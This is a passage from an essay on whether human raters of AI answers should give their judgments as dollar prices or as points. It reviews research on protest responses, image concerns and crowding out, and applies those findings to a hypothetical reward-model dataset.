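If the developer does offer money, such as the fifty dollars to approve the letter, the peace deals suggest checking more than the average rating. Suppose everyone rates the harm of the forged letter at 8 out of 10 without an offer. With the offer, the 46% of raters who regard the matter as sacred raise their rating to 9, and everyone else lowers theirs to 7. The average falls only to 7.92, although every rater has changed their judgment. To detect this, the developer would have to ask each rater whether any benefit could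 justify the harm.

Asking people about their sacred values could also affect the ratings. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people accepted harms to their protected values in 36% of cases when they judged specific risks first, but in only 18% when they first answered general questions about those values. Asking about sacred values in a separate session would be safer.

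## Twenty-two objectionable proposals and the refusal to name a price

A rater who thinks no sum could justify the forged letter may leave the price box empty. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) studied how often people refuse in this way and what they mean by it. They asked people to put prices on proposals by businesses and governments. They had written most of the proposals to be objectionable, and none concerned AI.

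### Eleven proposals each

The 248 participants, mostly young people who had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper in Oregon, each judged 11 of 22 proposals. In one, a drug company would sell poorer countries medicines that every industrialised country had banned. In another, soldiers could pay to avoid foreign service. Four of the 22 were neutral versions of objectionable ones. For example, in one proposal an insurer would charge black and white customers different rates for life insurance, and in the neutral version the rates would differ between smokers and non-smokers.

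Participants first rated on five-point scales whether they agreed with each proposal, whether they would reject it however great the benefits, and how they felt about it overall. Anyone whose feelings were negative or undecided then answered a willingness-to-accept (WTA) question. For a power company's proposal to spend less on pollution controls, for instance, they named the smallest yearly saving on their electricity bill that would lead them to approve. They also said whether it was right to put a dollar value on such a thing, and whether any payment could be enough.

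Unlike the CardinalPrefs question, this is an explicit taboo trade-off for anyone who holds the matter sacred, as is an offer of money to approve the forged letter.

Many participants refused to name a price. One left the box empty and wrote beside it, "You could not pay me to increase dolphin deaths." Others demanded as much as ten billion dollars. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore needed rules for deciding which answers were protest responses.

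They counted every zero as a protest, because it seemed to make no sense to dislike a plan but approve it for nothing. They also counted any sum above a generous limit, which ranged from $450 off a hospital bill to $12,500 off a $25,000 car. Blanks were harder to interpret, since a participant might just want more information, so they counted a blank as a protest only if the participant also agreed that pricing the matter was wrong or that no payment would be enough.

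| Response to the price question | Neutral proposals | Objectionable proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped it because their feelings were positive | 67% | 23% |
| Named a price within the limit | 19% | 28% |
| Left a blank, with no other sign of protest | 3% | 3% |
| Left a blank as a protest | 5% | 23% |
| Wrote zero | 4% | 8% |
| Named a sum above the limit | 3% | 15% |
| All protest responses | 12% | 46% |

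The gap between 12% and 46% is partly due to the skipping rule. People already favoured most of the neutral proposals, so they skipped the price question for those. Among the responses that did reach the price question, protests made up 35% for neutral proposals and 60% for objectionable ones.

Everybody answered the three approval scales, so only the dollar question had a problem with refusals. This means the experiment has all four measurements needed to calculate an interaction for unusable answers:

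(59.6% − 0%) − (35.4% − 0%) = 24.2 percentage points

If only blanks count as unusable, the figure falls to about 11 points. Either way, the dollar question produced more unusable answers about objectionable proposals than about neutral ones. But the neutral proposals weren't quality flaws like a wrong oven temperature, and the people who disliked them were an unusual minority. The result is a reason to expect the same interaction with AI answers, but it doesn't show how large that interaction would be.

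### Requiring an answer

In a second experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues dropped the skipping rule and required everyone to give a dollar amount. They asked 719 students in Texas about three of the earlier proposals: leaving a dangerous stretch of highway as it was, selling shelter animals to laboratories, and letting soldiers pay to avoid being sent to fight terrorism. Participants rated their willingness to accept a tax cut in return for each proposal, from 1 (never) to 10 (definitely), and then named the smallest cut they would take.

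Despite the requirement, participants left 23% of the price boxes empty. In another 16% of cases, they asked for more than the researchers' limit of $1,500 or, for the soldiers, $2,500 a year. The combined protest rate was 39%. Other limits gave essentially the same results.

Only 2% of the answers were zeros, and the people who gave them didn't disapprove more than anyone else. Lichtenstein and colleagues left zeros out of the protest count this time, which casts some doubt on their decision to include them in the first experiment. Without zeros, the protest rates in that experiment would be 38% for objectionable proposals and 8% for neutral ones, so the difference doesn't depend on counting zeros as protests.

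If a rating page requires a number, a rater who is determined to refuse can still type 0 or 999999, and those are harder to recognise as refusals than a blank.

### What the refusals still measured

The protests were still useful, because knowing how many people protested against a proposal's price was almost as good as asking how much they disapproved of it. Lichtenstein and colleagues scored each response to the price question 0 if the participant felt positively about the proposal, 1 for an acceptable price or an ambiguous blank, and 2 for a protest. They then averaged the scores for each proposal and compared them with the averages on the five rating scales. The correlations among these six measures ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, with a median of 0.95.

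Some of this agreement comes from the scoring, which automatically gave anyone with positive feelings a protest score of 0. Averaging over more than a hundred people also hides much individual variation. In the second experiment, the correlation between individual ratings and the logarithm of the price each person named was only moderate, between −0.42 and −0.48.

Participants who asked for larger annual tax cuts tended to disapprove more strongly, even when the sums were far beyond what any government would grant. In the second experiment, those who asked for $1,000 rated their willingness to accept the proposal at 4.63 out of 10 on average. The average was 3.56 for those who named a five-digit sum, 1.65 for seven digits, and 1.40 for eight or more. The first experiment showed much the same trend. A cap on prices would erase this difference.

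Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that people were using dollar amounts to express an attitude, as Kahneman and colleagues had argued about public issues. In the animal shelter example, laboratories need so few puppies and kittens that even $1 per household would be an unrealistically large saving, yet the geometric mean of the demands was $273. An animal lover who asked for only 75 cents would seem cold-hearted.

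But analysts keep this information only if they treat a refusal as disapproval. Taken literally, a zero in reply to a WTA question means that the person would approve the proposal for nothing, which groups the strongest critics with people who don't mind. Dropping the protests instead would remove 46% of the responses to the objectionable proposals, including many of the most disapproving.

Every participant was asked for both ratings and prices, so the experiment can't show whether thinking about prices changed the ratings. It does show that people who won't give a usable price can often still give a clear moral judgment.

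### Why the worst proposals were easy to judge

A blank might suggest that the rater found the question too hard. To check, Lichtenstein and colleagues had participants rate possible reasons for rejecting each proposal. The reasons fell into two groups, one mainly of feelings such as anger and disgust, and the other of difficulties such as conflicting considerations or too little information.

People found the least and most objectionable proposals easiest to think about, and those in the middle hardest. Among the 13 proposals with above-average disapproval, reported difficulty fell as disapproval rose (a correlation of −0.80). Among the other nine, difficulty rose with disapproval (0.82). Under the researchers' "bad-easy" hypothesis, plainly wrong proposals are easy to think about because people see no need to go into the details.

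Another possibility is that hard thinking makes a bad proposal seem less awful. The researchers tested this by making some participants remember a seven-digit number and scrambling the sentences of some proposals. In another experiment, with 274 people, they told some to think hard and others to attend to their feelings. None of this had much effect on disapproval, so they favour the bad-easy explanation, though they don't rule out the other.

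Remembering the number lowered the typical demand from $647 to $396 for the highway and from $365 to $210 for the animals, while ratings of willingness stayed about the same. The fall for the soldiers was similar in size but less statistically certain (p < 0.09). These were a few of many tests, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Still, the results suggest that a distracted rater's prices may shift by about 40% when the underlying judgment hasn't changed.

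If the bad-easy explanation is right, a quick refusal can signal certainty, and common quality checks could remove such responses. *Benefits beyond health in the willingness to pay for a quality-adjusted life-year*, a study of health spending, excluded people who finished the questionnaire in under nine minutes and anyone who explained an answer of zero by saying that the value of health can't be expressed in money. A developer who applied similar filters to judgments of harmful AI answers might discard the clearest ones.

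Researchers disagree about whether more explanation would persuade people who refuse to name a price. Lichtenstein and colleagues think it would help with proposals that are merely difficult, but not with taboo ones. They point out that in Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment, 61.8% of the people with strict protected values still refused even at the smallest risk. Baron and Leshner put more weight on those who gave way. Either way, clearer instructions would be useful to a developer because they would help the raters who are confused.

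### How valuation surveys treat protests

Economists have long dealt with protest responses in surveys about public goods. *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) reviewed 254 samples from 157 studies. On average, about 18% of responses were protests, and the highest rate was 59%. This average may be lower than the Oregon experiment's partly because most such surveys ask what people would pay, but the topics and coding rules also differ.

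Protest rates depend on whom researchers ask. In *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems*, 16.4% of the general public protested against paying to control invasive species, compared with 4.3% of lake association members. Raters who already care about AI safety might likewise be more willing than the public to put a price on it.

People also protest for reasons unrelated to sacred values. Uehara, Tsuge and Ota (2018), in *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea*, surveyed people in Japan about three conservation projects. In 2015, protest rates were around 40%, and the most common reason respondents gave was that paying wasn't their responsibility. A rater could think that the AI company should pay to fix its chatbot. This objection applies to the oven temperature as much as to the letter, so it would reduce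 the number of usable prices without creating an interaction.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a protest. Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, found one study that counted people as having a true value of zero when they struggled to price things such as pain or their child's safety. Other studies coded similar difficulties as protests. In several studies that separated protests from true zeros, protests made up between 50% and 73% of zeros. Many studies don't make this distinction. Sendi, Ramadani and Bornstein (2021), in *Prevalence of Missing Values and Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation*, reviewed 49 studies of dental care and found that only 9 of the 28 that reported zeros did. A follow-up question about people's reasons would also have helped to interpret the zeros in *PRISM-X*.

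Researchers most often handle protest responses by dropping them. According to one rule that Rankin and Robinson quote, a person who finds pricing unethical "must be dropped from the sample" when researchers calculate the average. This can shrink the sample considerably. In *Willingness to pay for measures to increase use of active school transport*, 94% of people supported a programme to get more children walking or cycling to school, but 600 refused to pay for it. The researchers classed 343 of them as protesters and removed them, which left 769 responses.

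Dropping these people is harmless only if they would have named much the same prices as everyone else. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, warn that dropping them can bias the sample when the tendency to protest depends on the person or the survey. The direction of the bias is less clear. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' second experiment, people who left blanks disapproved more strongly than those who named ordinary prices. But Pennington, Gomes and Donaldson (2017), in *Handling protest responses in Contingent Valuation surveys*, found in a health survey of 13,657 people in nine European countries that those who protested on only some questions named lower prices than those who never protested, by 53 to 86% on four of the five questions.

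Much of this difference probably comes from why people protested. Pennington and colleagues counted only those who said that the government should pay for health care, whereas many of the Oregon protesters thought that no payment could make the proposal acceptable. A developer would misjudge the first group by treating every refusal as extreme disapproval, and the second by treating every refusal as indifference.

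People can also protest while naming an ordinary price. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 people in Germany how much more they would pay for eggs and meat if farmers treated the animals better. They asked nearly everyone for reasons, not just those who bid zero. About 32% gave a protest reason, such as that animal welfare is a moral question that money can't settle, but only about 9% both gave such a reason and bid zero. A survey that questioned only zero bidders would have missed most of the protesters.

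In this survey, dropping the protesters with zero bids raised the average price by only 4 to 8%, depending on the question, while dropping unusually high bids lowered it by 27 to 40%. The high bidders tended to be altruistic and strongly concerned about animal suffering, so a developer who removed similar bids as errors might lose the raters who cared most. Twenty people entered figures such as 9999999. If a person explained that the figure was meant to express a high value, Frey and Pirscher capped it at the highest other bid, which was €30 or €100 depending on the animal.

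### Filling the gaps with plausible prices

Pennington and colleagues recommend multiple imputation. A statistical model fills in a plausible price for each person who refused, based on what is known about them, such as age, income and answers to other questions. The researchers repeat this several times with different plausible prices and combine the results so that the final estimate reflects the uncertainty about the missing prices.

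They tested the method on 7,938 real answers by hiding some of them and trying to recover the original average. In every scenario, imputation had less error than the Heckman model, an older method that adjusts for each person's probability of refusing. In one scenario, high prices were more likely to be missing, as might happen with ethical flaws.

Imputation still relies on the people who did answer. One version fills each gap with a price that a similar person named, so it can't produce a price higher than the highest one named. If every rater who considers the forged letter an outrage refuses to price it, the model can fill those gaps only with prices from less outraged raters.

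### Ten raters and two flaws

Suppose ten raters are asked how much they would pay to remove an ethical flaw. Six say $5 and four refuse to name a price. All ten say they would pay $4 to fix a clumsy style. The developer averages the prices to decide which flaw matters more.

| How the developer codes the four refusals | Average for the ethical flaw | Average for the style flaw | Flaw that ranks higher |
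|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | $5 | $4 | Ethical |
| Counts each as $0 | $3 | $4 | Style |
| Borrows a price from another rater | $5 | $4 | Ethical |
| Counts each as $50, the developer's cap | $23 | $4 | Ethical, by almost six to one |

The raters' answers are the same in every row. Borrowing gives the same result as dropping because everyone who named a price said $5. If q is the share of raters who refuse, m the average price among the others and c the amount the developer assigns to a refusal, then

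average = (1 − q) × m + q × c

With four refusals in ten, the ethical flaw comes to $3 + 0.4c, where c is the dollar amount assigned to each refusal, so it ranks higher whenever c is more than $2.50. The developer can't determine from the raters' prices whether a refusal should count for more than that.

If refusals count as zero, the ethical flaw falls behind once more than 20% of raters refuse. It would stay just ahead, at $4.10, with the 18% average refusal rate from environmental surveys, but would drop to $3.05 with the 39% rate from the Texas experiment. People are more likely to refuse when a flaw is more objectionable, so counting refusals as zero could make the worst flaws look the least important.

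The median is $5 under all four rules, but it doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't reflect the four refusals. If six raters had refused instead of four, the median would be $0 under one rule and $50 under another.

Each pair in the CardinalPrefs training data has only one rater, so a refusal would leave no other prices to average, and dropping it would remove the pair from the data. Suppose raters would pay $2 to avoid a rude remark but refuse to name a price for avoiding forged letters. The remaining data would then suggest that avoiding an ethical flaw is worth about $2, and the value of preventing fraud would have to be estimated from the value of politeness when training the reward model.

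When a rater won't name a price for a pair of answers, the developer can still use the rater's pick in ordinary training. The developer could also collect a rating of the harm on the same page and use it in place of the missing price, since Lichtenstein and colleagues' participants readily rated proposals that they wouldn't price.

Raters could also have a button for declining to name a price, followed by a question about why. If a rater says that no sum could justify the harm, the developer can use the harm rating instead of a price. If the rater thinks the company should pay, the developer can ask how much. If the rater can't think of a figure, the developer can reasonably impute one. Tired raters could also use the button to skip work, so the developer should check whether raters who use it for objectionable proposals, such as forged letters, use it just as often for harmless questions,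 such as oven temperatures.

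## Saving a life: a single offer compared with a price list

A rater who refuses every price for the forged letter may be following an absolute rule, or may just want to look principled. The same wish could affect raters who do name a price, because offering a large sum to stop a fraud can improve their moral image, which is how good they seem to others and to themselves.

Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, tested how the wish to look good affects answers to two kinds of money question. Some participants received a single offer, and others worked through a list of prices. The experiment shows that the form of a money question can change a moral choice. It can't show whether dollars distort judgments more than points do, because every question involved money, and nobody in it judged AI answers.

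### €100 or a life

The 697 participants, in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, could either take money for themselves or have the researchers donate €350 to Operation ASHA, a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. Using medical studies and the charity's figures, the researchers calculated that €350 would treat five patients and save one life on average.

Participants with the single offer chose between €100 and the donation. The price list had 21 rows, with amounts from €0 to €200 in steps of €10, and participants chose between the money and the donation on each row. A random draw then picked one row, and only the participant's choice on that row counted. In each session the researchers carried out the choices of only two participants.

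The list is a simpler form of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which people reveal their bid by where they switch from the donation to the money. Suppose Bob would give up at most €90 for the donation. If he kept choosing the donation until €120 and the €110 row were drawn, he would give up €20 more than the donation is worth to him. Because his answers don't affect which row is drawn, he does best by answering honestly. He should therefore make the same choice on the €100 row as he would if €100 were the only offer.

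This argument assumes that Bob doesn't care how his answers look. Bénabou and colleagues add that concern to the payoff from a single offer:

(v × e − c) × a + μ × v̂

Here e is the benefit to others and v is how much the person cares about it, so v × e is what the donation itself is worth to that person. The money on offer is c, and a is 1 if the person donates and 0 if not. The last term is the value of moral image, where v̂ is how caring the person appears from the choice and μ is how much that appearance matters to them. The observer can be someone else, or the same person later, who remembers the choice but not the feelings behind it.

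### Discouragement, cheap talk and the cheap act

Let e equal 1, so that v is in euros. Half the population are like Bob, with v = 90, and half are like Alice, with v = 190. Observers know this but can tell the two types apart only by their choices.

Suppose image matters a little, with μ = 0.24. Alice turns down the single offer of €100. If Bob does too, observers can't tell the two apart and credit both with the average of 140. Being credited with 140 instead of his actual 90 is worth 0.24 × (140 − 90) = €12 to Bob. This outweighs the €10 he loses by giving up €100 for a donation he values at €90, so he donates.

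On the list, Bob can pass for Alice only by choosing the donation on every row up to €190. This would cost him €10 on the €100 row, €20 on the €110 row, and so on up to €100 on the €190 row, a total of €550. Each row has a 1 in 21 chance of coming up, so his average loss is about €26. Looking like Alice is worth at most 0.24 × (190 − 90) = €24 to him, so he answers honestly and takes the money at €100. This is the discouragement effect, in which the list makes looking good so expensive that people with a weak concern for image don't try.

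Two other effects make exaggeration cheaper on the list. If k is the highest sum that Bob turns down, his average loss from exaggerating is

L(k) = Pr(v × e < c ≤ k) × (E[c | v × e < c ≤ k] − v × e)

The first factor, the cheap-talk effect, is that Bob's exaggeration costs him something only if the draw lands on one of the ten rows from €100 to €190, which happens 48% of the time. The second factor, the cheap-act effect, is that when the draw does land there, the average price is €145, so he loses €55 on average instead of the €100 he would lose at the price he claimed. Multiplying 10/21 by €55 gives the same €26.

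If image matters a lot, with μ = 0.8, Alice will hold out to the end of the list to set herself apart. Copying her would lose Bob €31 on average. Being taken for an average person is worth 0.8 × 50 = €40 more to him than being found out, so he turns down every sum. But turning down a single offer of €180 would cost him €90 for certain, and even looking exactly like Alice is worth only €80 to him, so he takes the money.

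| Bob's concern for image | Single offer of €100 | €100 row of the list | Single offer of €180 | €180 row of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the money | Takes the money | Takes the money | Takes the money |
| Weak (μ = 0.24) | Donates | Takes the money | Takes the money | Takes the money |
| Strong (μ = 0.8) | Donates | Donates | Takes the money | Donates |

The model therefore predicts that the single offer produces more donations when image matters a little, and that the list produces more when image matters a lot. With only two types of people and evenly spread prices, both results can occur at the same price only if that price is above the middle of the list. The experiment used €100, exactly the middle. Bénabou and colleagues argue that a more varied population would smooth out such gaps, but the test fits their general idea better than it fits the exact model.

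### What happened with and without an audience

To keep concern for image low, the researchers paid some participants in sealed envelopes. A randomly chosen participant who knew nothing about the choices handed out the envelopes, so not even the researchers could link a choice to a person. Only one other person, an anonymous partner, saw a participant's choices.

Before choosing, the others learned that a projector would show their choices on a wall. They would also have to read the choices aloud to a committee of three students, who would rate how well they had behaved.

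| Concern for image | Donated, single offer of €100 | Donated, €100 row of the list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58.8% | 48.3% | −10.5 points (p = 0.065) |
| High | 62.5% | 71.9% | +9.4 points (p = 0.070) |

The order reversed as predicted, but neither difference is significant at the 5% level, and Bénabou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. There is stronger evidence that an audience matters more with the list. An audience raised donations by 23.6 points with the list and by only 3.7 points with the single offer. The difference between these increases, 19.9 points with a standard error of 7.3, is significant at the 1% level.

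### The voucher test

People may simply find a price list confusing or be drawn to the middle of it. To check, the researchers ran a placebo experiment with 366 new participants from the same pool. They replaced the donation with a €35 voucher for the university's online shop, which sells things like sweatshirts. The single offer was €10, and the list ran from €0 to €20. Choosing the voucher doesn't make someone look like a better person, so concern about image should not affect the choice.

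The voucher was chosen by 25.3% of people with the single offer and 29.8% of those with the list, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The form of a money question therefore seems to matter for a moral good but not for an ordinary one. If the same is true of AI feedback, a developer could find that a pricing method works well for questions about oven temperatures and wrongly assume that it works for requests to forge letters.

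That doesn't prove an interaction, though, because a significant result in one experiment and an insignificant one in another may not differ significantly from each other. Bénabou and colleagues don't report a test of the difference, but their standard errors allow a rough one. With low concern for image, the list's effect was 15 points lower for donations than for vouchers, with a standard error of about 7, which is just significant at the 5% level. With high concern for image, the effects differed by only 5 points, which is well within chance.

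Unlike the donation experiment, the voucher experiment took place online during the pandemic and had no version with an audience. It also lasted about 13 minutes instead of an hour and used sums a tenth as large. Any of these differences could have affected the result, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the donation or the voucher.

### Refusing every sum on the list

A consequentialist judges actions only by their results. Bob is one, since he weighs the good that the donation does against the money and the effect on his image. But when he cares a lot about his image, he turns down everything on the list, just like someone with a sacred value, who thinks a life must never be traded for money. A researcher couldn't tell the two apart from their answers alone.

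In the experiment, 26.4% of people given the price list turned down even €200 when concern for image was low, and 43.8% when it was high. Participants were randomly assigned to face the committee, so the audience probably accounts for most of the 17-point difference. Bénabou and colleagues treat 26.4% as an upper limit on the share of people who would refuse at any price. The true share could be far lower, because a consequentialist might well think saving a life is worth more than €200. A list that went up to €20,000 would have been more informative, but the researchers would have had to be ready to pay that much.

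The same doubt applies to protest responses to pricing questions. Some people who write that no payment could be enough may mean it, and others may be saying what a decent person is supposed to say.

### Evidence for a sense of duty

Some refusals are sincere. In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, Chen and Schonger (2022) looked for people who care about making the right decision whether or not it has any effect. They asked participants in Zurich how much of 20 Swiss francs to give to Doctors Without Borders. Participants wrote down the amount and sealed it in an envelope. A wheel then determined whether the researchers opened the envelope and carried out the decision or shredded it unread. Participants knew beforehand that the chance of opening was either 3 in 16 or 15 in 16.

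A pure consequentialist should write the same amount in both cases, because the decision has results only if somebody opens the envelope. A person who puts duty before everything else should too. But someone who cares about both should give more when the envelope will probably be shredded. Suppose this person values the sense of duty satisfied by giving one more franc at 50 centimes. If the envelope is certain to be opened, the franc costs 100 centimes and isn't worth giving. If the chance of opening is 3 in 16, the franc costs about 19 centimes on average, so the person gives it.

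Participants gave 38% of their money when their envelope was unlikely to be opened and 25% when it was likely to be. These figures come from only 71 of the 264 envelopes, because the shredder destroyed the rest. The difference was significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis, but at the 5% level in a comparison of medians. In a larger online experiment, 902 people divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross. They gave 18% when their decision was certain to count and 27% when it had a 1% chance of counting. The overall trend was significant at the 5% level.

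Chen and Schonger also considered whether participants were aiming for a particular average donation. In some versions the charity received nothing if the shredder destroyed the decision, and in others it received the full amount. As the chance of opening fell, people aiming for an average should have given more in the first case and less in the second, but participants gave more in both.

The shredder hides the choice from everyone except the participant, who still knows what is in the envelope. Someone who likes to feel generous can also expect to give up less money for that feeling when the envelope will probably be shredded, which is the cheap-talk effect again. Chen and Schonger distinguish duty from self-image, but their results fit either. Other evidence is weaker. *Identity as Self-Image*, a research review by Bénabou and Henkel (2025), describes an experiment by Zachary Grossman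 in which people became only slightly more generous when the chance that their choice would count fell from certainty to one in three, and the change was not statistically significant.

In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) asked German students to click anonymously on the statement "I support the destruction of the environment". The students understood that the click would do nothing except send €15 to a charity for children with cancer, but 40% refused. Across the six main games, between 20% and 44% of choices put a principle ahead of the consequences. The same people didn't do so consistently from one game to the next, although Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, suspects that this may depend on which dilemmas the researchers chose. If people are inconsistent, a developer can't take one refusal as evidence that a rater has absolute principles and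 will refuse elsewhere.

### When the price is free and the employer can see it

Exaggerating on the list cost Bob €31 on average. A CardinalPrefs rater pays nothing for naming a price, so L(k) is zero at any price. Even a weak wish to look good or sense of duty could therefore raise the price raters name for an answer that refuses to forge the letter, but not for one that gives the correct oven temperature.

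An experiment by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter, which Bénabou and Henkel describe, supports this prediction. People said what they would pay to protect endangered animals or to get a restaurant voucher, and some of them actually had to pay. They offered significantly less for the animals when the payment was real, but real payment made no significant difference for the voucher. This experiment is more relevant to CardinalPrefs than the tuberculosis experiment because it varies both the kind of good and whether people actually had to pay. However, it compares real payments with hypothetical ones rather than dollars with points.

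It also weakens Whitfill and Slocum's defence of hypothetical payment, which relies on the 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues. Bénabou and Henkel cite the same meta-analysis as evidence that hypothetical payments are generally much higher than real ones. Even if the average gap across many kinds of goods were small, the gap for moral goods could still be large.

The exaggeration may not extend to every ethical question. Bénabou and Henkel report that people answered the trolley dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, much the same way whether or not their answers had consequences. The dilemma doesn't set the participant's own interests against other people's, and people disagree about the right answer, so neither choice clearly makes the participant look better. Prices for refusing to forge the letter could therefore be too high even if prices for an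 answer about a disputed political question are not.

Raters are often observed too, because developers check their work and may reward or drop them based on it. A rater who offers $2 to protect a grandmother from fraud might therefore worry about seeming callous. The committee in Bonn was much more intrusive than an employer who might look at a spreadsheet, but it couldn't affect anyone's future income. An employer's scrutiny could also lower prices, since a rater who wants to look careful may avoid naming $10,000. The CardinalPrefs bonuses gave raters another reason to stay close to the price they expected others to name.

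If a developer did use real payments, the best format would depend on how closely raters felt watched. In the example, when Bob cares little about his image, the list reveals his true value of €90, while the single offer of €100 leads him to overstate it. When he cares a lot, he turns down everything on the list but answers a single offer of €180 honestly. A developer would therefore have some reason to use a list if it can guarantee anonymity, and a single fixed price if it can't. This advice relies on one experiment at one price, and it doesn't apply to stated prices, where no money changes hands in either format.

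A rater who wants to look principled can give the forged letter the worst possible score without paying anything, just as they can name a large dollar amount without paying it. Concern for image is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer points to dollars. The main difference is that a ten-point scale, unlike a dollar scale, limits how much the rater can exaggerate.

The size of the problem is also uncertain. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, a study with 6,421 participants, tested the common theory that people avoid learning about the harm they cause to protect their image. Concern for image played a part, but a much smaller one than earlier research had suggested. A developer could measure how this concern affects raters by telling a random half that a reviewer will see their answers under their names and promising the others anonymity. Both halves would judge ethical and quality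 flaws, some in dollars and some in points. If attaching names raised the dollar prices of ethical flaws but changed little else, the developer would know that raters set some of those prices to look good.

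## Payment and moral motivation: waste sites, paid punishment and volunteers

The audience in Bonn made people more generous, probably because giving up money for a good cause looked admirable. Payment can undermine that effect. Someone who warns a bank about a forged letter for free looks public-spirited, but if they received $5 for each warning, they may seem to be doing it for the money and may decide not to warn the bank at all.

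Crowding out is a loss of moral or intrinsic motivation caused by payment. The money also gives people a reason to act, so they may end up doing more or less than before. Researchers have studied crowding out in residents, parents, blood donors and players of economic games, but these experiments didn't involve rating AI answers.

### How payment could weaken a motive

One explanation is reputation, or what Bénabou and colleagues call moral image. When someone is paid for a good deed, observers may think they did it for the money. *When Payment Undermines the Pitch* reports that people with a financial incentive to promote a cause seemed less sincere and were worse at persuading others to donate. When the incentive was instead a matching donation to the cause, which a selfish person would have no reason to want, promoters did no worse than those with no incentive.

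Payment may also change what people think the situation is about. In Fiske and Tetlock's terms, it can move an act from communal sharing to market pricing. A rater may see flagging a forged letter as protecting somebody's grandmother, but if each flag earns ten cents, the same rater may start to wonder whether that is enough.

A third account, cognitive evaluation theory, concerns people's sense of acting freely. People who feel that a reward controls them come to see the activity as something they do for the reward, and lose interest when the reward stops. Psychologists therefore usually look for crowding out after the reward has ended, whereas economists look for it while the reward is still on offer.

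*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes health trials that allow both tests. In a review of 19 studies, smokers who received financial incentives were more likely to quit while the incentives lasted, and at a later follow-up they were no less likely than other smokers to have quit. A review of nine weight-loss trials found no difference at follow-up. But people who stop smoking mainly help themselves, so they have less moral credit to lose than someone who protects a stranger.

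Payments can also have opposite effects on the same decision. Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, note that private rewards have increased contributions to the common good in a number of situations by making them less costly, although other evidence shows them weakening people's willingness to contribute. A simple inequality combines the two effects. A person acts if

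m − d + p > c

where m is the value they place on doing the right thing, p is the payment, d is the part of m that payment destroys and c is the cost of the effort. Suppose flagging the letter is worth $3 to a rater's conscience and takes $2 worth of effort. Without payment, the rater flags it. If any bonus destroys $2 of the moral value, a 50-cent bonus leaves the rater with 3 − 2 + 0.50 = $1.50 of motivation, which is less than the effort costs. The bonus has to exceed $1 before the rater will flag the letter again, and has to reach $2 to restore the original motivation.

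### A nuclear waste site in Switzerland

The best-known case comes from a 1997 paper by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, who asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, with and without compensation. According to Solving for Pattern's blog post *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance fell from 50.8% without compensation to 24.6% with it in a survey of 305 residents. In another survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

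The size of the offer made no difference, though offers went as high as $8,700 per person. A fixed loss of motivation doesn't easily explain this, because a large enough payment should make up for it. Some residents may have seen the offer as a bribe and refused it on principle, much as the absolutists did in Ginges and colleagues' peace deals. However, many of the Swiss residents would have accepted the site for nothing.

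Another possible cause, besides crowding out, is that residents took the offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. That could change a person's mind even if their sense of duty hadn't weakened. The offer was also hypothetical, so residents gave up no real money by refusing it.

The closest parallel in AI feedback is offering raters money to approve the forged letter. If they became stricter after such an offer, the developer would need to know whether they felt insulted or had concluded that the letter must be unusually harmful.

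### Fines for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested what happens when a penalty puts a price on bad behaviour. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and if they were late, a teacher had to wait. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The centres removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

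| Period | Late collections per week, average centre with the fine | Late collections per week, average centre without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled in the centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after they removed it. On the crowding-out account, parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they were buying. This service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

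Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling their child. They could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. This would also explain why lateness didn't fall when the fine ended, because parents still knew how mild the centre's response would be. The researchers don't think every fine would backfire, and a very large one would presumably get parents there on time.

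*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with ten centres, found the same pattern. Lateness rose while the fine was in place and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people online and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and the fine didn't change their moral view of lateness in the way Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. The field studies are better evidence of what parents do, since people may not foresee that they will treat a fine as a fee. But the survey is a reason to doubt that the fine affected parents by removing their guilt.

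If a developer deducted ten cents for each harmful answer a rater missed, raters might treat the deduction as the price of working fast, or conclude that a missed fraud isn't very serious. If they respond as the parents did, cancelling the deduction wouldn't restore their earlier care. The effects of one pay scheme could therefore carry over into the next, so an experiment should assign different raters to different schemes.

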